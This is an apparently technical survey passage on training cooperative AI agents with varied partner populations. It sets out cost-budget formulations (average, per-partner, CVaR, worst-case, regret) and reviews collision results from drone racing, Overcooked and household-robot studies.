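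The mix of partners in a training pool can affect safety, as the corridor example shows. Suppose half the partners always keep left and half always keep right. A robot that keeps left collides with half of them, whereas a robot that waits gets past them all, so a robot trained on reward alone learns to wait. But some self-play runs may have settled on fixed roles in which the partner waits. If a share $w$ of the pool waits and the rest are split evenly between left and right, waiting succeeds with probability $1-w$ and keeping left succeeds with probability $w + (1-w)/2$. Keeping left earns more reward once $w$ exceeds one third. At $w = 0.4$, a robot that maximises reward gets past 70 per cent of its partners and collides with the other 30 per cent.

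If the robot met the same partner repeatedly, it could use its memory to learn which side that partner keeps to, but it has no such evidence at the first encounter. Two robots that have both learned to wait for partners that do not adapt make no progress when they meet.

### Habits that the pool lacks

Self-play partners are trained to maximise the game's reward, so once fully trained they have only the habits that the reward favours. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so all the fully trained partners make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still want to cook with tomatoes, and the fictitious co-play agent then spoils their plan. The paper proposes including partners with varied preferences, even preferences that earn less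 reward.

For a similar reason, a pool can lack partners that are both skilled and careless, such as a hurried courier who knows the building well and takes unsafe shortcuts. If the designers train every partner under the same cost budget, the finished partners will mostly be careful, and the ego agent will encounter carelessness only in early checkpoints, which are also bad at the task.

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) varied the partners' rewards. Each partner had one random weight for its teammates' rewards and another for its loss aversion. Designers could use the same method to create partners that differ in how averse they are to collisions, though Villin and colleagues did not do this.

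Another approach rewards the population directly for being varied. Maximum-entropy population training gives the partners a bonus for the entropy of their combined behaviour. With $\bar\psi$ as the average of the partners' policies and $\alpha$ as the weight of the bonus, the partners maximise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_R(\psi_k,\psi_k) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[H(\bar\psi(\cdot \mid s))\right],$$

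where $H$ is entropy and the expectation is over situations $s$. The ego agent then trains with the resulting population.

The partners can earn this bonus by acting more randomly or by differing more from each other. The entropy of their average policy equals the average entropy of the individual policies plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the policies differ. Eight partners that all act at random can therefore earn a high bonus without differing from each other. The bonus also applies to the population as a whole, so it does not prevent two partners from being near copies.

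*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measured this divergence for populations of eight partners in the five standard *Overcooked* kitchens. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical.

| Partner population | Average divergence | Divergence of the closest pair in any kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.336 | 0.005 |
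| CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* | 0.429 | 0.079 |
| Self-play in varied environments | 0.299 | 0.089 |

The maximum-entropy population was slightly more varied than the fictitious co-play population on average, but in one kitchen it contained two almost identical partners and had lower overall divergence (0.200 compared with 0.281). This measure counts every difference in action equally, so a different route to the onion shelf adds as much divergence as a different choice at a blind corner, although only the choice at the corner is likely to affect collisions.

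### Partners that call for different responses

In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024) choose training partners by the best responses they require. A best response to a partner is an ego policy that earns the highest possible return with that partner. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is minimum if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response in the set. If two partners have the same best response, the ego agent needs to practise with only one of them.

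Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, looks for $K$ pairs, each consisting of an ego policy $\pi_i$ and a partner $\psi_i$. It maximises the total return of the matched pairs, $\sum_i J_R(\pi_i,\psi_i)$, under two conditions for every $i \ne j$:

$$J_R(\pi_j,\psi_i) + \tau \le J_R(\pi_i,\psi_i), \qquad J_R(\pi_i,\psi_j) + \tau \le J_R(\pi_i,\psi_i).$$

Here $\tau$ is a small positive margin. Each matched pair must do better than either member would with a member of another pair. Every condition has its own Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts during training. The designers then discard the ego policies and train a single new agent with the $K$ partners.

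Earlier methods subtracted the returns of mismatched pairs with a fixed weight. A small game from Rahman and colleagues shows why this can fail. Each player picks A, B or C, and both receive the amount in the table.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ego picks A** | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| **Ego picks B** | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| **Ego picks C** | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A good pool needs one partner for each action. The matched pairs A, B and C earn 22 in total, and their six mismatched pairings earn 16. Replacing C with a second copy of B keeps the matched total at 22 but lowers the mismatched total to 12. A method that subtracts mismatched returns with any fixed positive weight will therefore score the pool with the duplicate higher than the pool with C. L-BRDiv's conditions exclude the duplicate, because a mismatched pair of Bs earns as much as a matched one.

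In this game, L-BRDiv consistently found all three responses, while the earlier methods found two. In a foraging task where agents can collect objects in six orders, it found five of the six in three runs and four in the fourth. An ego agent trained with L-BRDiv's partners had the highest returns in three of the four test environments and slightly lower returns than one other method in the remaining environment. Designers have to choose $K$ in advance. Rahman and colleagues also deliberately leave self-sabotaging partners in the search, which undermine anyone who does not act exactly like their intended teammate, because real teammates might behave that way.

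A more serious gap for safety is that best responses depend only on return. Suppose one partner leaves plenty of room in the corridor and another cuts in close. Driving past at full speed may earn the most reward with both, even if the agent has to slow down to avoid scraping the second. By the definition above, one partner can stand in for both, so the pool may omit the one that would train the agent to slow down. If the definition instead used the best response that stays within the budget, the two partners would count separately.

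Macop, the algorithm in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023), alternates between creating teammates that do badly with the current ego agent and training the agent to work with them. It stops when it finds no more incompatible teammates, so the number of partners is not fixed. Macop favours a new teammate $\psi$ that earns a high return with its ideal partner, differs from the other teammates, and earns a low return with the ego agent. Requiring a high return with an ideal partner excludes teammates that are useless to everyone. Across eight scenarios, Yuan and colleagues report average returns nearly 20 per cent higher than those of the methods they compared it with.

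Macop counts a teammate as compatible if its return with the ego agent is close enough to the ego agent's best return with any teammate. A pair that delivers quickly could pass this test even if it collides often. Adding a search for teammates that push the ego agent's cost over $d$ would target this problem directly. Unsafe teammates could still exist after the search stops finding them, because there are far too many possible teammates to check.

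### Varying the environment as well

Cross-environment cooperation trains one self-play agent in many environments, without varying its partner. The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}_m[J_R(\pi,\pi;m)]$, where $m$ is a randomly drawn environment. A habit that depends on one kitchen's layout earns little reward in the others, so this training should discourage some arbitrary conventions.

Training with a population of partners does not prevent all coordination failures. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* used a foraging task in which two agents must go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play failed when the goals were in new positions, and so did agents trained with a population of partners by fictitious co-play. Agents trained by cross-environment cooperation coped with the new positions but did worse with new partners.

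The proposed remedy, cross-environment co-play, applies fictitious co-play across environments. Several agents train by self-play in many environments, and the designers save checkpoints of each. The ego agent then trains with a random partner in a random environment:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{m,\,\psi}\left[J_R(\pi,\psi;m)\right].$$

The ego agent also learns to predict the next state, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. With new partners and new goal positions, it scored about twice as high as an agent trained with cross-environment cooperation. Some of this difference may come from the prediction task rather than partner variety, because only the ego agent had that task, and removing it lowered the agent's cross-play scores in another test.

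In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, the co-play agent had higher average returns than five other agents, including ones from fictitious co-play and maximum-entropy training. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. Its partner population had the lowest average divergence in the table above, so variety in partners' actions alone seems to be a poor predictor of the ego agent's performance.

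The training still covered a limited range of partners and environments. The ego agent trained with six partners and their checkpoints. The environments had different starting layouts but the same actions, rewards and physical rules, so an agent trained this way would have no experience of, for example, a wet floor on which both robots need longer to stop.

### Four ways to apply a cost budget

With a population of partners, the ego agent has one expected cost per partner, $c_k(\pi) = J_C(\pi,\psi_k)$. A constraint has to specify how to combine these costs. Suppose that the budget is 5, that 90 per cent of partners produce a cost of 2, and that the other 10 per cent produce a cost of 30.

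**Average cost.** If $p_k$ is the share of encounters with partner $k$, the simplest constraint is $\sum_k p_k c_k(\pi) \le d$. The average in the example is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 30 = 4.8$, which is within the budget even though the cost with one partner in ten is six times the budget. Because the average is under budget, the single multiplier shrinks, and training puts less and less pressure on the agent to improve with the dangerous partners. The result also depends on the assumed mix of partners: if the dangerous group made up 11 per cent, the average would be 5.08, which is over budget. In a fictitious co-play pool, the mix depends on how many checkpoints the designers saved, which has no particular connection to the partners the agent will meet in the corridor.

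**One constraint per partner.** Every $c_k(\pi)$ must be at most $d$, and each partner has its own multiplier, $\lambda_k$, which follows the usual update using only that partner's cost. With a step size of 0.01, a dangerous partner's multiplier rises by 0.25 at each update, while the other multipliers stay at zero. Training therefore concentrates on the partners whose cost exceeds $d$.

The stricter constraint need not reduce reward much. In the corridor pool, 40 per cent of partners wait, 30 per cent keep left and 30 per cent keep right, and the budget is 0.1 collisions per encounter. Under an average constraint, the ego robot can keep left in a third of encounters and wait in the rest. It then gets past 63.3 per cent of its partners but collides with right-keeping partners a third of the time. Under separate constraints, the robot can move in a fifth of encounters, picking its side at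 random. It then collides with each kind of moving partner 10 per cent of the time and gets past 62 per cent of its partners.

Estimating a separate cost for each partner is harder. With 96 partners and 1,000 episodes per update, each partner appears in about ten episodes. If the true collision rate with one partner is 1 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing no collision in those ten episodes, so that partner's multiplier will usually fall when it should perhaps rise. Designers could average the cost estimates over many updates or sample the more dangerous partners more often.

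**A tail measure.** Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of partners. In the example, the worst 10 per cent have an average cost of 30. The worst 20 per cent include as many partners with a cost of 2 as with a cost of 30, so their average is 16. Both exceed the budget. One way to calculate the measure is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_z \left( z + \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_k p_k \max(0,\, c_k(\pi) - z) \right),$$

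where $z$ acts as a threshold and only the costs above it count towards the sum.

The level $\alpha$ determines how rare dangerous partners have to be before averaging can hide them. If only 1 per cent of partners had a cost of 30 and the rest had a cost of 2, the worst 10 per cent would again average 4.8 and meet the budget. The measure also has to be applied to each partner's mean cost over many episodes, because the worst single episodes would include some that were costly only by chance.

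The worst-partner constraint $\max_k c_k(\pi) \le d$ requires the cost to stay within the budget $d$ with every partner. For a finite list of partners, this is equivalent to setting one constraint per partner. The training methods are also closely related. Dividing each multiplier $\lambda_k$ by the sum of the multipliers turns them into shares, as if an adversary were choosing how often the ego agent meets each partner. The two formulations differ in practice when the worst case covers every conceivable partner instead of a finite list.

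| Constraint, with a budget of 5 | Value in the example | Verdict | Closest test that used reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.8 | passes | fictitious co-play maximises average return |
| One per partner | 2 or 30 | fails with 10 per cent of partners | L-BRDiv uses separate multipliers to create partners |
| Tail, worst 10 per cent | 30 | fails | none in these studies |
| Worst partner | 30 | fails | Villin and colleagues maximise the lowest return |

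All four formulations are only proposals here, because none of these studies tests them as cost constraints on a population of partners, though other work may have. Ordinary constrained training already uses average costs and multipliers, but with a single team. The results for reward do not show which formulation would work best for cost.

### When a partner can force a collision

A constraint that covers every conceivable partner can be impossible to meet. In the corridor game, a robot that waits is always safe, but in an open warehouse a faster robot can drive into one that is standing still. If a hostile partner can force an expected cost of 28 whatever the ego agent does, no policy meets a budget of 5. The multiplier for that partner then grows at every update without limit, and the agent gives up reward with all its other partners to slightly reduce a cost that it can never bring within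 budget.

Designers can restrict the set of partners. The definition of ad hoc teamwork already excludes openly hostile teammates, because all the agents share an objective, although a robot with a faulty sensor may be just as dangerous. A sensible minimum is to include a partner only if some ego policy could stay within the budget with it:

$$\min_{\pi'} J_C(\pi',\psi) \le d.$$

This still does not guarantee that one policy is safe with them all, as in the corridor without waiting, where one partner keeps left and another keeps right. Villin and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the ego agent's choices always have some effect on the return, which is enough to give a reward-maximising agent something to learn. If the same assumption is applied to costs, a partner could satisfy it by causing a cost of 20 or 30, depending on what the ego agent does, and still make a budget of 5 impossible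 to meet.

Minimax regret deals with impossible partners in a different way. Regret is the gap between the best return that any policy could earn with a partner and the return that the ego agent earns:

$$R(\pi,\psi) = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi',\psi) - J_R(\pi,\psi).$$

Training minimises the largest regret over partners. If no agent can do well with a particular partner, regret with that partner is zero, so that partner no longer influences training.

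A cost version of regret would measure how far the agent's cost is above the lowest achievable with the same partner. Suppose the agent's cost is 12 with a hesitant partner and 30 with a hostile one, and the lowest achievable costs are 1 and 28. Training for the worst cost would concentrate on the hostile partner, where the agent can reduce its cost by at most 2. Training for the worst regret would concentrate on the hesitant partner, where it can reduce its cost by up to 11. Regret can direct training towards avoidable costs, but designers need to check separately that each cost is within the budget, because the agent's cost with the hostile partner is 30 even though its regret is only 2. They also need to keep reward in the objective, because a robot might achieve the lowest cost by never leaving its charging station.

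*ROTATE* (2025) trains the ego agent against a generator that creates new teammates with whom the agent's regret is high, while the agent learns to reduce that regret. Macop's generator has a similar objective. Without its diversity term, and with equal weights on the other two terms, a teammate's objective is exactly the ego agent's regret.

Selecting partners by regret does not remove every unreasonable one. For example, a self-sabotaging robot might swerve into anyone who does not first turn twice on the spot. A teammate that knew to do this would have no collisions with the robot, so the ego agent's regret is high, and training may devote a lot of effort to a partner that nobody will ever build.

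### Worst-case training in practice

Villin and colleagues compared the worst-return and worst-regret objectives with a uniform average over partners in two *Overcooked*-style kitchens. They trained with a pool of ten partners. Partners were more likely to be drawn if the ego agent did badly with them, but 5 per cent of draws were completely random, to keep the estimates for all partners up to date. The table gives average results over three runs with a separate set of partners. Each delivered soup was worth 20.

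| Training objective | Average return | Lowest return with any partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case return | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Uniform average over partners | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

Compared with a uniform average, both worst-case objectives roughly doubled the lowest return and also raised the average return. The higher average is surprising because the uniform objective targets the average directly. Villin and colleagues suggest that changing the mix of partners during training worked like a curriculum. In one kitchen, the agent trained on the uniform mix never learned to work with at least one of its training partners.

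The difference in largest regret between the two worst-case objectives is within the margins of error. The regret objective also requires much more computation, because the designers have to estimate the best possible return with every partner. Villin and colleagues trained a separate agent for 10 million steps to get each estimate, compared with up to 40 million steps for the ego agent. They think errors in these estimates may have worsened the regret method's results.

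A simpler experiment shows a disadvantage of training for the worst partner. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The worst partner always defects, so the agent trained to maximize its worst-case return met only that partner and learned to defect. It never learned what to do with a partner willing to cooperate. A corridor robot that trained only with the most dangerous partner might likewise learn to wait for everyone.

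This experiment also tested how well worst-case training extends to new partners. Villin and colleagues prove that if every new partner is within a distance $\epsilon$ of some training partner, the worst-case return over an episode of $T$ steps falls by less than $\epsilon T^2 r_{\max}/2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. The distance between two partners is the sum of the differences in their action probabilities, in the situation where that sum is largest. The same argument works for costs, and the resulting bound is about as demanding as the earlier one for a nearly identical partner.

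The 512 new partners in the prisoner's dilemma were within 0.5 of the training partners. At that distance, the bound allows the worst-case return to fall by up to 11.25 points. The agent's worst-case return in training was only 3, so the bound guaranteed nothing. Yet its lowest return with the new partners was also 3, probably because a player who defects in every round gets at least 1 point per round from any partner, and so at least 3 in total.

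## What varied training partners do to collision rates

An agent in a kitchen game may deliver more soups with new partners but still bump into them just as often, so higher scores from population training do not show that the training prevents collisions. Three studies, on racing drones, a kitchen game and household robots, measured both collisions and task performance, but none trained its agents under a cost budget.

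### Five ways to train a racing drone

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained quadrotors to fly three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, at speeds up to 22 metres per second. They trained the policies in simulation using PPO, and the training regimes differed mainly in which other drones were on the course.

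| Training regime | Opponents during training |
|---|---|
| Single-agent | none, and the policy cannot observe other drones |
| Independent PPO | three other drones that learn at the same time |
| Fictitious self-play | earlier versions of the same policy |
| League play | earlier versions of the same policy 75 per cent of the time, otherwise some of 20 fixed policies |
| League play without an attention encoder | the same as in league play |

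Fictitious self-play resembles fictitious co-play, except that the partners are earlier versions of the learning agent. The researchers saved a version every 100 training rounds, about 55 in all, and picked recent ones more often as partners. By the end of training, the latest version was about 37 times as likely as the first to be picked.

The league's 20 fixed policies were four single-agent policies, which fly the fastest line as if nobody else were there, and 16 snapshots of four independent PPO agents at various stages of training. If all 20 appeared equally often, the single-agent policies made up only 5 per cent of the league agent's opponents.

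The network's attention encoder combines observations of any number of other drones, in any order. Without it, league play did worse than single-agent training, and the drones hit gates more often than they hit each other. Varied opponents evidently help only if the network has a suitable way to represent them.

Racing is competitive, and the reward includes a small bonus for being ahead. But a collision usually ends the race for both drones, so both benefit from avoiding one. In this respect they are like the corridor robots, although a cooperative partner would have less to gain by squeezing through a narrow gap.

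### Racing against copies

Independent PPO drones almost always avoided the partners they had trained with, because the four policies had learned compatible racing lines. When each policy raced copies of itself, average completion fell to about 60 per cent, presumably because the copies had all learned the same line and got in each other's way.

This is direct evidence that collision avoidance can depend on particular partners. It falls slightly short of a cross-play test because four copies are bound to steer toward the same line. Drones from separate training runs might steer toward different lines, so their crash rate could be higher or lower.

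Completion is the share of the race's 21 gates that a drone passes before it crashes. It makes racing look safer than it is, because a drone that crashes just before the last gate still has a completion of 95 per cent. If only crashes end a race early, the share of drones that crash is at least 100 per cent minus the average completion, so at least 40 per cent of the independent PPO drones crashed when they raced copies of themselves.

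League drones also raced copies of themselves, in groups of up to eight. Averaged over all group sizes, their crash rate was 23.30 per cent, compared with 77.99 per cent for single-agent drones. Geles and colleagues describe this as a reduction of more than 50 per cent; the relative reduction is about 70 per cent.

However, these figures are limited evidence about unfamiliar partners, since the league agent had trained mostly with earlier versions of itself. The single-agent drones are also a weak baseline because they could not see the others, and in races of four they had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate. The comparison therefore combines the benefits of seeing other drones, practising with them and practising with varied ones.

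The average also does not show the effect of crowding. With eight league drones, completion fell to 56 per cent, so at least 44 per cent crashed. The drones had trained in groups of four, so this test changed the number of partners but not the kind.

### Checkpoints alone or a wider league

Comparing league play with fictitious self-play shows what the 20 fixed policies contribute. When four copies raced each other, average completion was about 90 per cent under both regimes, so the wider league had no visible benefit. The wider league did help in larger groups, where completion fell less with league play than with fictitious self-play.

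Part of the 30-point difference in completion between independent PPO (60 per cent) and fictitious self-play (90 per cent) may reflect familiarity with the opponents rather than the use of checkpoints. Each drone faced copies of itself, which closely resemble the latest training partners of a drone trained by fictitious self-play but are unfamiliar to an independent PPO drone.

The mixed races are a better test. Geles and colleagues took four policies from each of the five regimes and drew 1,000 line-ups of four drones from this pool. Each line-up raced from 64 sets of starting positions, for 64,000 races in total. Drones trained by fictitious self-play completed about 80 per cent of the course on average. League drones had the highest completion and were also faster, averaging 4.96 seconds per lap compared with 5.06. Most crashes were collisions with opponents, except among the drones without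 the attention encoder.

Single-agent drones failed to finish most of these races but won more often than any other kind. A designer who looked only at wins would therefore have picked the least safe policy.

The league's advantage in mixed races probably comes from practice against the kinds of opponents that appeared in the test. Of the 20 policies in the test pool, four came from single-agent training and four from independent PPO, the two methods that also produced the league's fixed opponents. Drones trained by fictitious self-play had not raced against either kind during training.

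Some test policies may have been training opponents. Geles and colleagues describe the test as including strategies the agents had never encountered, but they do not state whether the training and test pools overlap. Both pools contain exactly four single-agent policies, which could be the same four. The designers could test whether a league prepares drones for new kinds of opponents by leaving one kind out of the league and then racing the drones against it.

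### Nine races with a human champion

Real drones running the league policy also raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone racing champion. Geles and colleagues used the policy as trained in simulation, without any data from him. They count each drone or pilot in a race as one trial, so the 12 drone trials in the last row come from only four races.

| Race | Number of races | Average completion, league drones | Average completion, human |
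|---|---|---|---|
| One drone and the human | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three drones and the human | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |

In one of the one-against-one races, the drone and the human's aircraft touched. The drone still finished, so its 100 per cent completion rate does not reflect the contact. In the races with three drones, none collided with the human's aircraft, but two drones collided with each other in one race. At least two of the nine races would have violated a hard constraint against any contact between aircraft.

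The drone and the human made contact once in nine races, a rate of 11 per cent. With so few races, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 48 per cent, so the true rate could be close to zero or almost one race in two.

Schaepper's own crashes matter for a constraint on joint outcomes, because a drone can fly without fault and still make the people around it less safe. He completed all ten of his solo time trials, but only about half of the course when he raced the drones. He explained that pilots who fall behind early have to take riskier lines to catch up, and that tightly packed groups of drones made overtaking harder to plan. The pressure to win probably explains much of this, so the effect may not carry over to a shared task.

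According to the paper's summary, training with varied artificial agents leads to safer interaction with humans. But only league drones flew against Schaepper, so the races cannot show that these drones were safer for him than drones from the other four regimes would have been.

### A penalty instead of a budget

The racing reward includes a penalty for coming close to another drone and a further penalty for a collision. In tests with four copies of the same policy, a larger penalty for closeness made the drones safer but slower. Geles and colleagues chose a weight that kept lap times competitive and gave a completion rate of just over 89 per cent, so almost 11 per cent of the drones must have crashed. Meeting a safety limit of 0.01 crashes per drone per race would require about a tenfold reduction.

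Geles and colleagues also argue that robust coexistence depends on demanding interactions between agents, not on "isolated safety constraints". But they did not train any drones under a constraint, so their experiments do not compare the two approaches. League play with a cost budget would combine them.

### Creating partners by blocking states

Random seeds may not give fictitious co-play enough different conventions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates variety deliberately by penalising partners for approaching chosen states. In the corridor, penalising the left side would produce a partner that keeps right, and vice versa.

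A single network learns to play all these partners, because it receives the blocked state $\tilde{s}$ as an extra input. With one blocked state, the reward at each step is

$$\tilde{R} = R - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s' - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the state the team has just reached, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The penalty grows as the team gets closer to the blocked state, so the partners learn to finish the task by another route.

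The ego agent learns at the same time from the ordinary reward. It plays with copies of itself about half the time, and otherwise with partners that avoid a blocked state. It does not know which state is blocked, so it has to respond to what the partner does.

Blocking an essential state, such as the spot where cooks pick up plates, would make a partner useless. The method therefore estimates $\Delta V(\tilde{s})$, the amount by which the team's expected return falls when $\tilde{s}$ is blocked, and chooses states with probability

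$$P(\tilde{s}) \propto e^{-\beta\, \Delta V(\tilde{s})}.$$

Training starts with $\beta = 0$, which makes all states equally likely, and gradually raises $\beta$ to 1, so that blocks that badly hurt performance become rare. This keeps the partners competent but gives the ego agent less practice with partners who fail at an important step.

Kang and colleagues note that constrained reinforcement learning uses similar penalties to keep agents out of unsafe states. In this study, the penalties only make the partners different from one another, and the ego agent never receives them. For safety, designers could block the states in which a partner leaves plenty of room. That would produce skilled partners that cut in close, a kind that ordinary populations tend to lack. Nobody in this study tried this.

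### Many conventions and too few partners

The method's largest gain came in Multi-Destination Spread, where four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must cover four different goals. All 24 ways of assigning the agents to the goals work equally well. The table shows the average return per game, with cross-play partners trained by the same method.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
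|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 990.0 | 77.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987.0 | 236.3 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 960.0 | 127.6 |
| GAMMA, which samples partners from a generative model | 942.5 | 146.1 |
| E3T, whose partners mix in random actions | 990.0 | 130.8 |
| State blocking | 982.0 | 957.2 |

Independent PPO agents paired with strangers earned less than the roughly 100 that a team would earn by keeping just one goal covered throughout. Fictitious co-play used ten seeds with three checkpoints each. Its ten finished partners could follow at most ten of the 24 assignments, which may explain why the method helped so little.

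In this game, agents that try to enter the same square go back to where they were. The return therefore shows only that the agents failed to spread out, not how many times they collided.

State blocking also had a tuning advantage, because Kang and colleagues chose its penalty strength and number of blocked states separately for each environment, while the other methods used common or standard settings. This seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 700 points, but it could account for some of the smaller gaps in *Overcooked*.

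State blocking had the highest cross-play return in four of the five kitchens and came within 6 points of the best method in the fifth. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, it scored 168, compared with 107 for fictitious co-play. Its score fell to 38 without the partners that avoid blocked states, and to 69 when the ego agent trained only with those partners and never with copies of itself, so the new partners helped but were not enough by themselves.

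### Collisions per delivery

Kang and colleagues then tested seven methods with 40 people. Each person played 35 one-minute games, one with an agent from each method in each of the five kitchens, without knowing which method the agent came from. They counted a collision when one cook tried to move and the other was in the way. State blocking had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants rated it highest for coordination.

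Collisions per delivery depend on how often the cooks collide and how many soups they deliver. State blocking also led to the most deliveries, so it would have the lowest rate even if every method caused the same number of collisions. The last column below shows the rate if every game had exactly six collisions, a number assumed for illustration. The deliveries are averages from games between people and agents.

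| Training method | Deliveries per game | Collisions per delivery, if every game had six collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| GAMMA | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| E3T | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| State blocking | 2.9 | 2.1 |

On this measure, a state-blocking agent could cause almost twice as many collisions per game as a fictitious co-play agent and still look slightly safer. An advantage over E3T would be more convincing, because the state-blocking and E3T agents made a similar number of deliveries.

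The safety constraint determines whether a designer needs to know collisions per delivery or collisions per period. If a hospital needs 30 deliveries a day, however long they take, collisions per delivery determine the daily total. If the constraint instead limits collisions over a fixed period, such as a shift or a one-minute game, a faster agent can exceed the limit even with fewer collisions per delivery, because it makes more deliveries.

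Collisions in *Overcooked* only waste time, and a person who keeps pushing against a stationary cook adds another collision with every attempt. The count therefore measures how much the partners obstruct each other, and it would not separate harmless delays from dangerous impacts.

### Household robots and real people

Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat 3.0*, counted collisions between a robot and a person in a simulated home. The robot helped its partner move two objects. One version of the robot trained with a single partner that learned alongside it. Another trained with three scripted partners. The first moved only one object, the second only the other, and the third both.

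Training with several partners improved task performance with new simulated partners. The version trained with one partner completed 98.5 per cent of its tasks with that partner but only 50.9 per cent with a mixed group of ten. The version trained with three partners completed 71.8 per cent with the same group. Each version had trained with about a third of the ten, so success with completely new partners was probably lower.

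Thirty people then controlled the partner, with ten games for each version of the robot. The robot hit the person in 12 per cent of games (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 19) after training with one partner and in 13 per cent (8 to 20) after training with three. Training with more partners therefore had no visible effect on collisions, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate increase or decrease. If the safety limit were collisions in 10 per cent of games, both observed rates would exceed it, but the true rates could still be below it.

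One likely reason is that the scripted partners chose different objects but all used the same route planner to walk between rooms. Training with partners also taught the robot only which skill to use next, such as going to an object or picking it up. The skills themselves stayed fixed, so the robot had little opportunity to learn a safer way past someone in a doorway.

Human partners may also have masked differences between the two versions. They often moved aside or changed their plans to suit the robot, and every game with a person succeeded, although the robots had often failed with simulated partners. Puig and colleagues conclude that their simulated partners do not accurately capture how people and robots interact.

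The task also has a large effect on the collision rate. In a separate test, a robot had to find a simulated person and follow them at a distance of 1 to 2 metres. About half of the episodes ended in a collision, whether the robot used a learned policy or a hand-written rule with a map of the home.

Training with more partners does not guarantee more variety. Puig and colleagues trained a robot with eight partners that had learned from different random starting points. Its success rate fell from 92.2 per cent with familiar partners to 48.5 per cent with the mixed group, no better than that of a robot trained with one partner. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) describes the same problem in a table-setting task, where most partners in a randomly seeded population always reached for the bowl. A robot trained with them did not adapt to a partner who preferred to start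 with the fruit.

None of these studies covers warehouse robots. Their collision figures are not comparable because some count blocked steps, some count touches and others count crashes. The table lists what each comparison measured.

| Study | Partners in training | Partner in the test | Outcome measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geles and colleagues | three drones that learned together with the ego drone | copies of itself instead of those three | race completion | fell from almost perfect avoidance to about 60% completion |
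| Geles and colleagues | own checkpoints, with or without a wider league | three copies of itself | race completion | about 90% either way |
| Geles and colleagues | own checkpoints, with or without a wider league | drones from five regimes | race completion | about 80% without the league, higher with it |
| Geles and colleagues | wider league | human champion | contact with the human | one in nine races, with no other regime tested |
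| Kang and colleagues | fictitious co-play or state blocking | agents from other seeds | return | 236 and 957 |
| Kang and colleagues | state blocking or six other methods | 40 people | blocked moves per delivery | lowest with state blocking, helped by its higher number of deliveries |
| Puig and colleagues | one learned partner or three scripted ones | ten simulated partners, about a third familiar | task success | 50.9% and 71.8% |
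| Puig and colleagues | one learned partner or three scripted ones | 30 people | games with a collision | 12% and 13%, no clear difference |

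## Identifying the teammate and certifying a policy in advance

Training with varied partners prepares an agent for several kinds of teammate, but the agent still has to find out which kind it has met. It can do this by watching the teammate during the episode. Designers can also record episodes with a particular teammate in advance, and release a policy for the agent only if they can conclude from the records that it is safe enough. Both approaches usually start from a list of teammate types, each a policy that the teammate might follow.

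### Watching the partner

Suppose the list contains the policies $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_K$. The agent's belief $b_t(k)$ is the probability that it gives to type $k$ after $t$ observations. When the partner takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, Bayes' rule updates the belief to

$$b_{t+1}(k) = \frac{b_t(k)\,\psi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_j b_t(j)\,\psi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Types that made the observed action likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

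Suppose the partner in the corridor is equally likely to be a left-keeper or a right-keeper. The robots approach each other from a distance, and the partner moves slightly to one side at each step. If every movement is twice as likely under the partner's true type as under the other, the odds in favour of the true type double at each step.

| Steps observed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
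| Belief in the true type | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% | 99.2% |

If the robots meet after three steps, the ego robot still assigns an 11 per cent probability to having misidentified its teammate's type. Committing to a side on this evidence would exceed a limit of 0.1 collisions per encounter. Meeting a limit of 0.01 would take seven steps of observation, four more than the robot has.

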